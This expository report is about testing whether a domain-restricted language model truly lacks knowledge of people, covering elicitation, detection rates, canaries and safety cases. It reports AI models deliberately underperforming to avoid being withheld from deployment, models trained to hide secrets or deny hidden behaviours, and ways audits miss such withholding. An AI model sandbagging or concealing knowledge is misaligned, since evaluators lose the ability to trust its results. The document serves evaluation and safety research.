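A model with suppressed knowledge is also a poor guide to the effects of a leaky filter, because its knowledge of the subject is complete but hidden. A filter that missed a few thousand documents would leave scattered, half-learned knowledge that may take longer to bring out. Developers could study this by training a series of small models on the restricted corpus with known amounts of text about people added back, such as 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, and measuring the savings of each. Researchers could already try this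 for biology, because O'Brien and colleagues released models trained with filters of several strengths, including one that removed less than 1% of documents in the main stage. If savings became detectable only at 0.1%, a restricted model with no measurable savings might still have learned from up to that amount of text about people.

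## Why failed elicitation does not prove absence

Elicitation is any attempt to make a model show what it knows, including questions, probes and fine-tuning. If one method succeeds under good controls, the model has the knowledge. If all the methods tried fail, the model may lack the knowledge or the testers may not have found a method that works, and the results can look the same in both cases.

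### Success and failure as evidence

A model lacks a piece of knowledge only if no method would bring it out. Although a single success can prove that the knowledge is present, no number of failures can prove that it is absent, because testers can try only a few of the possible prompts, probes and training runs.

Cognitive scientists make a related distinction between competence, which is an underlying capacity, and performance, which is how someone expresses that capacity on a particular occasion. The distinction goes back to Noam Chomsky's 1965 work on language. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes a student who passes an exam by cheating and another who knows the subject but fails out of anxiety. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds a child who fails a false-belief test because she doesn't understand the question.

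Psychologists use the distinction between performance and competence to question both good and bad performance, but according to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, researchers who study language models almost always use it to question good performance. That habit is a poor fit for a restricted model, because claims that the model doesn't know something rely on bad performance.

A model's competence can differ from its performance. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes treating the probabilities a model gives to sentences as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. A model's probabilities may follow a rule of grammar even if it answers wrongly when asked which of two sentences is grammatical.

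### What it takes for a model to have an ability

Philosophers have long analysed abilities in terms of trying. On a simple version, a woman can swim if trying would result in her swimming. On a similar account of language models, a model has an ability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method for choosing words from the model's probabilities.

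A model is "trying" to do a task, in the sense used here, if an attempt at the task is the best explanation of its output, whether or not the model has an intention. Testers can check this by changing the input. If a model is trying to work out where David will look for the wine, its answer should change when David sees Marta move it, and should stay the same when the characters are renamed. A model that always answers "garage" fails this check even when "garage" is right.

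A restricted model's overall score can understate what it knows. Suppose a model responds to 160 of 200 belief stories with equations or unrelated text, and gets 36 of the other 40 right. It scores 18% overall, but 90% on the stories it attempted. The 160 other replies are weak evidence about its knowledge, because it never attempted those items. The 40 attempts might also all involve one easy kind of story, so testers should look for a prompt that gets the model to attempt the rest.

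The account requires reliable success because a program that picks words at random will occasionally answer correctly. It is also hard to apply if fine-tuning has stopped a model from ever attempting questions about people, because it is then unclear whether the model "would succeed if it tried". For an audit, it is safer to count such knowledge as latent, because further training could lead the model to attempt those questions again.

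### How much a failure should change the testers' minds

Failed elicitation is still evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives its strength. Let π be the probability, before testing, that the model has the knowledge, and let d be the detection rate, the chance that a set of tests finds the knowledge if it is there. If the tests never give false alarms, the probability that the model has the knowledge after they all fail is

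P(present | silence) = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π)

Suppose the testers start with even odds that the model has the knowledge, so π is 0.5. If the tests detect stored knowledge 80% of the time, a null result leaves a probability of 0.1/0.6, or 17%, that the model has it. If they detect it 30% of the time, the probability is 0.35/0.85, or 41%, not much below the initial 50%. To get the probability below 1%, the tests would have to detect the knowledge about 99% of the time.

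The detection rate is usually unknown. Testers can estimate it by running the tests on positive controls, which are models known to have the knowledge, but the estimate is very uncertain when there are few of them. If the tests catch 16 out of 20 controls, the estimated rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. For a model that had a 50% chance of having the knowledge before testing, the chance after the tests find nothing could then be anywhere from 5% to 30%.

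The detection rate also depends on how often the model shows the knowledge. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes this point about tests for harmful behaviour. A reproducible finding is strong evidence of the behaviour if the procedure rarely gives false positives. Finding nothing is evidence of absence if the behaviour would be common enough to expect in the test, but almost no evidence if it would be rare, because a harmful model would usually pass too.

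Suppose a model that knows about people would show it in one reply out of 1,000. Such a model would have a 90% chance of showing nothing in 100 prompts. If an evaluator initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model had this knowledge, 100 prompts with no sign of it would lower that probability only to 48%. After 3,000 such prompts, it would be about 5%. This calculation assumes that each prompt is an independent chance to reveal the knowledge, but experiments suggest that prompts can be far from independent.

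### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers have measured detection rates by training models to hold a known secret and then trying to extract it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 versions of Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion weights, to play a guessing game. Each version learned to give hints about its own secret word, such as "smile", without writing it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model had to infer it from examples of hints.

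The researchers tried each method ten times on each model. The table's last column shows the probability that at least one of ten attempts would succeed if the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Method | Single attempts that succeeded | Models that revealed the word at least once in ten attempts | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% | 0% |
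| Prompts designed to trick the model | 2.4% | 17.5% | 21% |
| Starting the model's answer for it | 2.0% | 15% | 18% |
| The same, after three turns of the game | 57.5% | 70% | over 99% |
| Reading the likeliest word from a middle-to-late layer | 16.5% | 35% | 84% |
| Having a second model guess from the hints | 54.5% | 95% | over 99% |

The detection rate on the same models ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the method, so a tester who only asked directly would have learned nothing when the models failed to give the word. Repeating a method also helped much less than it would if each try had an independent chance of success. Starting the model's answer for it after a few turns worked more than half the time, but 30% of the models never gave the word in ten tries. Evidently, a particular method never works on some models, so ten variations on it may be worth little more than two or three,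 and testers gain more by adding a different kind of method.

The most successful method relied on the hints, which a restricted model would not give. The secret-keepers had to use their word to play, but a restricted model might store something about people that it never uses in its work on bridges.

Later the same year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of secrets in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained new hidden-word models, as well as models that gave advice suited to a user of one gender while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. Another model, with 70 billion weights, followed encoded instructions in its prompt without revealing them. A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, had to guess the secret.

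The best methods again involved starting the model's answer or having it write the user's side of the conversation. With direct questions, these methods let the auditor identify the user's gender and the encoded instructions over 90% of the time. Nearly every method failed on the hidden word. The researchers found that their training had strongly suppressed the word in English, and success improved greatly when they started the answer and also asked for the word in another language. The models had learned the word, even though the earlier tests failed to elicit it.

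Methods that read the models' activations helped the auditor less, though they still helped in most cases. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations contained the secret in only some of its replies. As a control, the researchers took the same readings from the original model, before it had learned any secret. These readings didn't help, except slightly with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode.

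New methods can raise the detection rate on old models. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. On the same kinds of secret-keeping model, this method found the hidden word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. For the encoded instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. Even at the higher rate for the hidden word, a failed search is weak evidence of absence. If the chance that a secret is present starts at 50%, a failed search lowers it to 49% at a detection rate of 4%, and to 44% at 21%.

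### Whether a measured detection rate carries over

A detection rate measured on one set of models may be wrong for another, because it depends on how the models acquired the knowledge. For an earlier draft of their second study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the hidden-word models almost entirely on the game. This left such obvious traces in the activations that reading them worked unrealistically well. They then retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated conversation mixed in.

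In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) similarly found that an audit's success depends on how the model was trained. They used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit to it. Auditors succeeded more often with models trained on invented documents than with those trained on demonstrations. Further training against confessing made the audits even harder.

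In all these experiments, the researchers planted the secret by fine-tuning. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) avoids this by studying Chinese models that their own developers had censored. These models are more realistic, but they learned the censored facts from ordinary text and can state them fluently. A restricted model would more likely have fragments picked up from a few stray passages that it has never put into words.

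The auditors of the secret-keeping models also knew roughly what to look for. Cywiński and colleagues told their auditors whether the secret was a word, an instruction or a gender, and a random guess at gender would be right half the time. Testers of a restricted model know they are looking for knowledge of people, but this could take many forms. The published rates therefore probably overstate how often elicitation would succeed on a restricted model, although some obstacles in these experiments, such as training against confession, would not apply to it.

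### What the impossibility theorem proves

Testers would need fewer tricks if developers could train a model to honestly report whatever it knows. Paul Christiano and colleagues posed this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove that a broad class of training methods cannot guarantee a solution.

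In one example from Friedl and colleagues, a model learns to judge whether computer programs are correct, and an engineer grades its answers. Suppose the programs used in training are simple enough that the engineer is always right. This training could produce a model that gives its own best guess about each program, which is how the theorem defines honesty. It could also produce a model that gives the verdict the engineer would reach, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator.

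The two models give the same answer on every training program and earn the same reward. They differ only when a program has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, in which case the honest model reports the flaw and the simulator approves the program. A training method that uses only answers and rewards therefore cannot distinguish them.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The developers' feedback depends only on things they can observe.
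- The evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in at least one situation outside it.
- The training method is indifferent between "robustly capable" models, meaning models that adapt to earn the highest possible expected reward in all the training situations.
- The developers and the model divide the world into the same variables, and each question refers clearly to one of them.

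Under these conditions, training may produce the simulator, but the theorem doesn't show that it will, or how often. A companion theorem shows that if evaluators make predictable mistakes during training, every robustly capable model is a simulator, because copying the mistakes earns more reward than honesty does.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns training a capable model to answer honestly, using feedback on its behaviour. It doesn't cover training that uses the model's activations, or training that for some reason favours honest models over simulators. It also doesn't cover measuring a model without trying to make it honest, for example by timing how fast it relearns or recording how well it predicts people's chess mistakes. Such measurements may still detect latent knowledge.

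One consequence of the theorem is that developers who use human grades to train a restricted model to describe its knowledge could end up teaching it to predict the graders' verdicts, which is knowledge the restriction was supposed to keep out. A simulator has to predict what its evaluator will conclude. A model that knows nothing about people could not do this at first, but the grades contain information about the grader that it could learn from. Grading only questions that a program can check would reduce this risk.

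### Three reasons for silence

A model that has knowledge may fail to show it because the testers prompted it badly, because it shares no vocabulary with them, or because it is withholding the knowledge. These causes need different remedies and don't apply equally to a restricted model.

Poor prompting is the most likely cause of failed elicitation. A model trained on proofs and circuit descriptions may never have seen a question about a person in a story. Most of the techniques that work on chat models trained to keep secrets would be useless here, because they bypass a trained refusal, which this model doesn't have. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to two continuations, or using a story about engineers and valve logs, is more likely to help.

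Knowledge is harder to elicit when the model has no word for it. The hidden-word models knew their word in several languages, so the researchers could switch languages. A restricted model might have a useful representation of people that corresponds to no human word, such as "a component that acts on old readings and is slow at night". It could use this to predict an operator's mistakes and still fail every question containing "believes". Friedl and colleagues' theorem assumes this problem does not arise, and they ask what would count as an honest answer if the question referred to nothing in the model's picture of the world. Tests that require only predictions about behaviour do not need a shared word.

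Deliberate withholding has attracted the most attention from safety researchers. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reviews several experiments on it. In one, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of the answers right. The model then did worse, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

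Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model is better able to withhold knowledge strategically if it knows that it is an AI, that people may be evaluating it, and that its answers affect its later training. It would presumably also need some idea of what its testers are looking for. A restricted model is supposed to lack all of this knowledge, so if it were withholding strategically, the restriction would already have failed.

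Assuming that the restriction worked in order to rule out withholding would be circular, because the tests are meant to check whether it worked. Withholding makes the tests least sensitive to the models that know the most. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model knows nothing about people, a 40% chance that it knows a little and a 10% chance that it knows a lot. Their tests detect knowledge in 30% of models that know a little and 90% of models that know a lot. If the tests find no knowledge, the chance that the model knows a lot falls to about 1%. If models that know a lot withhold, so that the tests detect knowledge in only 20% of them, the chance falls only to about 9%.

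A model can also withhold knowledge without any strategy. The hidden-word models withheld their words because fine-tuning had trained them to, and they did not need to reason about their testers. The same could happen to a restricted model by accident. If developers penalised every output that mentioned people until such outputs stopped, they would train the model to be silent about people, whether or not it knew about them. Developers should therefore never use the tests as a training target. Test prompts can also give a model a reason to withhold knowledge, as they did when the mathematics model learned from its instructions that high scores would have consequences.

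Testers could look for signs of withholding in a model's other outputs. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) had models hide what they knew about subjects such as athletes or wars, then trained a classifier to recognise these models from short stories on unrelated themes. With smaller models, the classifier was 98% accurate when the models were fine-tuned to hide their knowledge, but 63% accurate when they were only prompted to. Fine-tuning had made the stories more repetitive and less fluent. With prompted models of 70 billion or more weights, the classifier did no better than chance, even when trained on stories from the same model.

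Developers control their own model's prompts, so they can rule out a hidden instruction to withhold knowledge. But a model that chose to withhold without being told to would probably resemble the prompted models, since no fine-tuning would have damaged its prose. If such a classifier found no sign of withholding, that would be good evidence against an accidental habit of silence but poor evidence against deliberate withholding.

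### Reading too much into a success

The opposite mistake is to see knowledge where there is none. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI scheming with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Many people thought she had invented a new phrase, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird.

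The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results with his own chimpanzee, Nim, but he recorded every session and analysed the signs statistically. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, mostly repeated requests for an orange. Terrace concluded that the animals might have been signing more or less at random until they got what they wanted.

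Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on teaching apes to sign relied on anecdotes, had few safeguards against bias, and never set out what the signing would look like if the apes had no language. They see the same faults in much of the work on AI scheming, and they want better experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

A restricted model could easily write something that seems to show an understanding of people but has a simpler explanation. Engineers write that water "wants" to run downhill and that a server "thinks" a file is unchanged. If a model trained on such text wrote that an operator "thinks the tank is full", a tester might conclude that it understands belief. But the model may only be using "thinks" as its training text does, for anything that stores a reading. A sensible null hypothesis would be that the model treats people like devices. Testers could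 reject it if the model predicted something true of people and false of devices, such as that an operator who badly wants to go home is more likely to misread the gauge.

Chance successes also accumulate. If a model lacks the knowledge but has a 1% chance of seeming to show it on each item, it has an 87% chance of doing so at least once in 200 items. A success is strong evidence of knowledge only when false alarms are rare. Suppose the tests detect real knowledge 80% of the time and testers start with a 50% probability that the model has it. A positive result raises that probability to 94% if the false-alarm rate is 5%, but only to 67% if it is 40%.

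The developers of a restricted model would want to find nothing, so their bias would be the opposite of the ape researchers', who wanted to find language. They would be tempted to stop searching early and to explain away each success as a figure of speech. Defining success beforehand and using scorers with no stake in the outcome each guard against both mistakes.

### How much filtering adds

Defenders of domain restriction can reply that these arguments leave out what is known about the model's training data. When a chatbot trained on billions of words about people fails to answer a question about them, there is reason to suspect that it has the knowledge anyway. But a restricted model's training data contains almost no text about people, which is a reason to expect ignorance even before testing.

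This is a good reply, and it matches practice in other fields. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises Google DeepMind for relying almost entirely on behavioural tests to support its claim that a model was unable to scheme, without arguing that such tests were enough. Safety engineers normally support a claim that a dangerous fault is absent with several kinds of evidence, including the reasoning behind the design. For a restricted model, that reasoning includes the filter.

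In the Bayesian formula, filtering lowers π, the probability that the model has the knowledge before any testing. If filtering lowers π from 50% to 10% and tests with an 80% detection rate then find nothing, the probability falls to 2%. If the tests have only a 30% detection rate, it falls to 7%. With the weaker tests, nearly all the confidence that the knowledge is absent comes from the filter, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether the 10% estimate is accurate.

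That figure is hard to justify. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models seemed to know very little hazardous biology, but Anthropic's weapons filter left two thirds of above-chance performance in place. Both findings come from testing the models, so using them to set π partly reuses the evidence filtering was supposed to supplement. An audit of the corpus is more independent because it doesn't depend on getting a model to answer.

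Filtering also lowers the detection rate. Any knowledge that survives it is likely to be faint and scattered, so tests that detect 80% of well-informed models might detect only 30% of models whose filter let some knowledge through. In that case the right figure is 7%, even though the tests did well on their positive controls. Developers could estimate the detection rate more realistically by planting small amounts of the knowledge in copies of the restricted model.

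The filter and the tests may also miss the same things. If the people who built the filter looked for words such as "believes" and "wants", and then wrote test questions with the same words in mind, both the filter and the tests could miss knowledge that entered through pages about outdated databases. Because the two failures would be linked, multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would overstate the evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Having a separate team write the tests without seeing the filter's definitions would make shared gaps less likely.

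How much filtering adds to the evidence of absence also depends on the kind of knowledge. For isolated facts, such as a mathematician's birthday, an audit that finds no trace of the fact in the training data may be better evidence than any test. Filtering is weaker evidence for regularities in behaviour, because a filter for passages about people would leave in records of electricity demand, from which a model could learn when people sleep. If testers thought it 95% likely that a model had learned this, and tests with an 80% detection rate found nothing, the probability would still be 79%, so they should suspect that the tests had missed it.

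Filtering can make it unlikely that the model learned the idea of a false belief from a story about people, but it is much weaker evidence that the model couldn't derive the idea from the text the developers kept.

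## Combining the measurements into a limited claim of ignorance

Tests that find no knowledge of humans in a model can't prove that it has none, so developers should make a weaker claim that an outsider could check and prove wrong. They have to state which knowledge they looked for, which model they compared theirs with, what methods they tried and how much effort they spent.

### Writing a testable claim

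Developers might claim, for example, that within 10 million tokens of fine-tuning on text about people, their model never scored more than five percentage points higher on false-belief questions than a model that had never been trained on such text. The comparison model could be one that was trained only on software-generated data and reasons about as well as theirs.

Finding no significant difference between the two models is not enough to support a claim of ignorance, because a small test would rarely detect a difference even if one existed. Suppose both models score close to 50% on 2,000 questions, and the restricted model is half a point ahead. The 95% margin of error on the gap is about three points, so the true gap is probably no more than 3.6 points, which supports the claim. With 200 questions, the margin would be about ten points, and the same half-point lead would not support it.

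The developers must also state how long the model could reason, which tools it had and whether the prompts explained anything about people. The evaluators' effort is harder to specify. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) suggests that evaluators keep revising their prompts, tools and fine-tuning until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings diminishing returns. Ideally, they would also keep going as long as they knew of any method likely to raise the score a lot.

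### Planting facts to test the tests

To find out what their tests can detect, developers can add invented facts to the training data at known frequencies, train a model, and see which facts each test finds. Privacy researchers call these insertions canaries.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, developed the method to find out whether language models memorise private data such as credit card numbers. In one experiment, they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a network on it. They then compared the probability the network gave to that sentence with the probabilities it gave to the same sentence with every other nine-digit number. If R is the set of possible numbers and the planted one has a given rank in the list, with 1 as the most probable, then

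exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

The planted number came first out of a billion, so its exposure was log₂ 10⁹, or about 30, the highest possible. The network assigned it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. A number not in the network's training data could land anywhere in the list, so half of such numbers would have an exposure below 1, and only about one in a thousand would reach 10.

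Exposure can reveal knowledge that a model's ordinary output doesn't show. The network would most likely have continued "The random number is" with a 0, although the planted number began with 2. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) likewise warns that a model may memorise an unusual canary and still be unlikely to reproduce it in normal use.

Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, by training it on a billion word sequences. Phrases that occurred once in a billion left no measurable trace, and a phrase planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10.

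The method doesn't depend on language. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) describes planting random DNA sequences up to 20 times each. Simple statistics could not distinguish these sequences from the rest of the data, except by length. The method is also practical in large training runs, since *Apertus* (2025) reports planting passages from old books between 1 and 128 times in the pretraining data of an openly released language model.

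### Working out a detection limit

A test's detection limit is the lowest frequency at which it reliably finds a planted fact. Different tests can have different limits for the same model. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion weights and added passages, biographies and test questions to the training data of one model in each pair. In an 8-billion-weight model, measuring loss detected a Wikipedia passage after four copies, while testing whether the model could reproduce the passage word for word detected nothing until 16.

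Suppose the developers of a restricted model have a corpus of 500 million documents. They invent 500 facts, each stating which of 1,000 parts a fictional engineer ordered. They leave 100 of these facts out of the corpus and add the other 400 in four groups of 100, with 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of each fact depending on the group. One test uses four-option multiple-choice questions. The other ranks all 1,000 parts by the probability the model assigns them and checks whether the correct part is in the top 100.

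| Copies of each fact | Questions answered correctly (out of 100) | Facts ranked in the top tenth (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 9 |
| 1 | 24 | 12 |
| 4 | 28 | 22 |
| 16 | 43 | 58 |
| 64 | 85 | 97 |

On 100 facts, a model that was guessing would get about 25 questions right and rank about 10 facts in the top tenth. Its chances of reaching 33 on the questions and 16 on the ranking would each be below 5%. By these thresholds, the questions detect facts at 16 copies, or one document in 31 million, and the ranking detects them at four copies, or one in 125 million. These limits apply to groups of 100 facts, and detecting a single fact would need a clearer signal.

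The ranking test complements an audit of the corpus. Auditors who read 30,000 documents from this corpus and find nothing about people can still have missed up to 50,000 documents that are about people. If many of those documents repeat the same facts, the ranking test should detect those facts. If each document states a different fact once, both the audit and the ranking test could miss all of them.

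### What changes the limit

A detection limit measured on one model applies only to models trained in much the same way. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies of a planted text left a weaker trace in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion. When they planted text only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not retained it. Developers should therefore scatter their planted facts through training, because the text a filter misses would also be scattered.

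Planted facts can also make one another easier to detect. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned models on data containing invented four-digit codes. In one OpenAI model, the median exposure of codes that appeared four times was 3.4 when every code appeared four times, but rose to the maximum of 13.3 when the data also included codes that appeared more often. The example with the fictional engineers has this flaw, because the facts with 64 copies could lower the apparent detection limit for the rest. The developers should train another model with only the rarer facts.

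Wei and colleagues found little interference of this kind, but they tested whether whole categories of planted text, such as book passages and biographies, affected each other during pretraining. The two results are compatible, since canaries with the same format probably help each other much more than book passages help biographies.

The text around a planted fact matters even more. When Schwarzschild and colleagues included the code in both the model's input and the answer it had to learn, the median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 repetitions. When they left the code out of the input, the median reached the maximum by 16 repetitions. With the code in the input, the model learned to copy it instead of memorizing it. Developers who planted facts that a model could copy or work out from the preceding text would greatly underestimate the sensitivity of their tests.

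### Why a concept of mind is harder to plant

Invented facts make good canaries because nothing else in the corpus hints at them, so developers know exactly how often each one occurs. Developers can also list the alternatives needed for the ranking. The idea that people act on what they believe has no such list, and nobody knows how many documents already suggest it, since even a page about outdated database copies may contribute. Planting the idea would take many stories, each of which would also teach the model other things about people.

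Tests that detect stated facts may also miss what a text only implies. Wei and colleagues planted conversations in which each speaker had a personality and a username. The models memorised the conversations, but did little better than chance when given a username and asked to choose the speaker's personality from ten options. They did better when given a personality and asked to choose from ten usernames, with the best model answering correctly 34% of the time for conversations planted in 64 copies.

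Developers could insert something in between, such as an invented habit that can be inferred from hundreds of log entries but isn't stated in any of them. For example, operators at a fictional plant might round their readings up before a holiday. *FictionalQA* (2025) is a useful model because it presents invented events in documents of many styles, which lets researchers distinguish learning a fact from memorising a string of words. A test that detected the operators' habit might still miss a general idea of belief. The closest check for that is to train small models with known amounts of text about people added back, as when measuring savings.

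### When agreement between tests adds little

If several tests find nothing, the developers' confidence should depend on whether those tests could all have failed for the same reason. Suppose two tests each miss 20% of models that have the knowledge. If their failures are independent, both tests miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of these models. If they fail on the same models, both miss 20%, and the second test has added nothing. With m as the miss rate of each test and ρ as the correlation between their failures, the chance that both miss is

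m² + ρm(1 − m)

A correlation of 0.5 gives 12%, three times the figure for independent tests.

Testers can estimate this by running both tests on the same positive controls. If each test misses 10 of 50 controls and the failures are independent, both should miss the same control in about two cases. Seven such cases would suggest a common cause. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) discusses the same problem for AI systems that monitor each other. Similarly, separate brakes on each wheel protect a car if one cable snaps, but engineers still have to look for anything that could disable all the brakes together.

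| Shared weakness | Methods it can affect | A check less affected by it |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of content about people leaves something out | Filter, audit, questions based on the same definition | Predicting people's recorded choices |
| The model cannot follow stories | Questions, log-probability comparisons, probes trained on stories | Belief items written as version logs |
| The testers' labels do not match the model's own concepts | Probes, fine-tuning on labelled examples | Describing neurons without choosing labels beforehand |
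| The twin reasons better than the restricted model | Comparison of scores, relearning speed | An earlier version of the twin with matching reasoning scores |
| The model withholds what it knows | Questions, games, predictions of choices | Audit of the corpus |

A clean audit and a failed probe are therefore stronger combined evidence of ignorance than a failed probe and wrong answers about the same stories. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* similarly reports that the company's tests of stealth were less independent than their number suggested.

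### Inability arguments in safety cases

Developers of ordinary AI models already make limited claims about what their models can't do, often as part of a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In an inability argument, a developer claims that a system is too weak to cause unacceptable harm even without restrictions.

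Clymer and colleagues set out what such an argument has to show. A red team, thinking like an attacker, works out how the system could cause harm and designs proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that the system could do if it were able to cause the harm. The system has to fail these tasks even after fine-tuning on examples of success, and the developers need grounds for believing that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability. The system must also remain incapable while people use and modify it, and the red team has to be about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the system are. Because some of this is hard to prove, Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, which developers can demonstrate by showing that the system also fails easier versions of the tasks.

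For a restricted model, the harmful strategy might be to design an unsafe bridge that reviewers approve. A proxy task would be predicting which flawed designs reviewers accept, and an easier version would be predicting whether they prefer tidy drawings to messy ones. It would be hard to show that the model remains incapable, because it could use information about people from its users' messages. The developers would have to either limit what users can enter or test the model with such information in its prompt.

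Clymer and colleagues think inability arguments can be strong but scale poorly, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. Domain restriction is an attempt to make models more capable without giving them those abilities, since a model might get better at physics without learning about people. But a better reasoner can also infer more about what it wasn't taught, so a claim that one model is ignorant would not cover its successor.

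Goemans and colleagues developed a template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template breaks this claim into narrower ones, for example that the model can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. For each step, developers list the defeaters, meaning the reasons it might fail. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure could choose tasks that the model does badly on. Every claim in the template is either true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions assign probabilities.

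### When developers cannot rule a capability out

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, arguing that a misaligned model would need both great stealth and an awareness of its situation to cause severe harm covertly, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. External reviewers judged the test results to be moderate evidence that the model did poorly at what the tests measured, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. They also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody was hiding anything. A restricted model that knew nothing about its reviewers could likewise design a dangerous bridge by mistake.

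Sometimes developers cannot complete the argument. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than earlier models. Anthropic was concerned that the model might significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below that level of capability, but Opus 4 did clearly better on related tests. Because Anthropic "could not rule out" that Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards, it applied them while it continued testing. Anthropic noted that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold.

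Anthropic explained that its policy at the time required the stronger protections for any model it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below a threshold, which put the burden of proof on the claim of inability. The company has since revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times, reaching version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI also chose to treat a model as capable in July 2025, when its *ChatGPT agent System Card* classed the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry.

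Developers still make inability claims in 2026, but the claims are narrower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons but not new ones, partly because it still had weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in an earlier model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. When a model clearly has a capability, developers can no longer claim inability and must rely on safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI decided that its upcoming Astra model needed extra safety measures before launch. AsiaOne's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026) reports that Astra could find more security flaws than the company's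 best public model.

The developers of a restricted model should likewise decide before testing what they will do if they can't rule out that the model knows about people. The cautious choice would be to assume that it can predict its reviewers and stop treating their approval as strong evidence that a design is good.

### Resolving a conflict between measurements

Suppose auditors read 30,000 documents from the corpus and find nothing about people. The restricted model scores 51% on false-belief stories and 85% on matching stories about photographs, which also suggests ignorance of minds. But a belief probe scores 82% on this model and 60% on an untrained network. Fine-tuning on 50 belief stories also raises the model's score to 88%, while a comparison model trained only on proofs needs 2,000 stories to reach the same score.

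Averaging these results would hide the disagreement. Testers can instead list the possible explanations and find further tests for which they predict different results.

| Explanation | Arbitrary facts about people, after training on other such facts | Belief probe applied to outdated database copies | New stories without telltale wording | Model before its final fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
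| The filter missed documents about people | Score rises | Worse than on people | Probe and fine-tuned copy still succeed | No better on belief stories |
| The model reuses an idea it learned from databases | No change | About as good as on people | Both still succeed | No better |
| The stories contain verbal cues | No change | Fails | Both fall to chance | No better |
| Fine-tuning taught the model to be silent about people | Score rises | Could go either way | Both still succeed | Much better |

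The last explanation also requires that the filter missed something, because fine-tuning can only silence knowledge that the model had already picked up.

Suppose the score on facts doesn't change, the probe scores 80% on database copies, the new stories make no difference and the earlier version of the model does no better. The model then most likely reuses an idea it learned from databases. If so, the audit was right, and removing more documents about people would not help. The developers should drop any claim that the model can't predict mistaken beliefs, since it learns to do so from 50 examples. They could still claim that they found no stored facts about particular people, and that their tests would probably have found facts stated in four or more documents.

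### Keeping the tests from teaching the model

Most of these tests expose the model to information about people. Testers can reset the model after each prompt and delete the copies they fine-tune. But a system with memory that lasts between sessions could still retain test material, so testers should run the prompts on a separate copy too.

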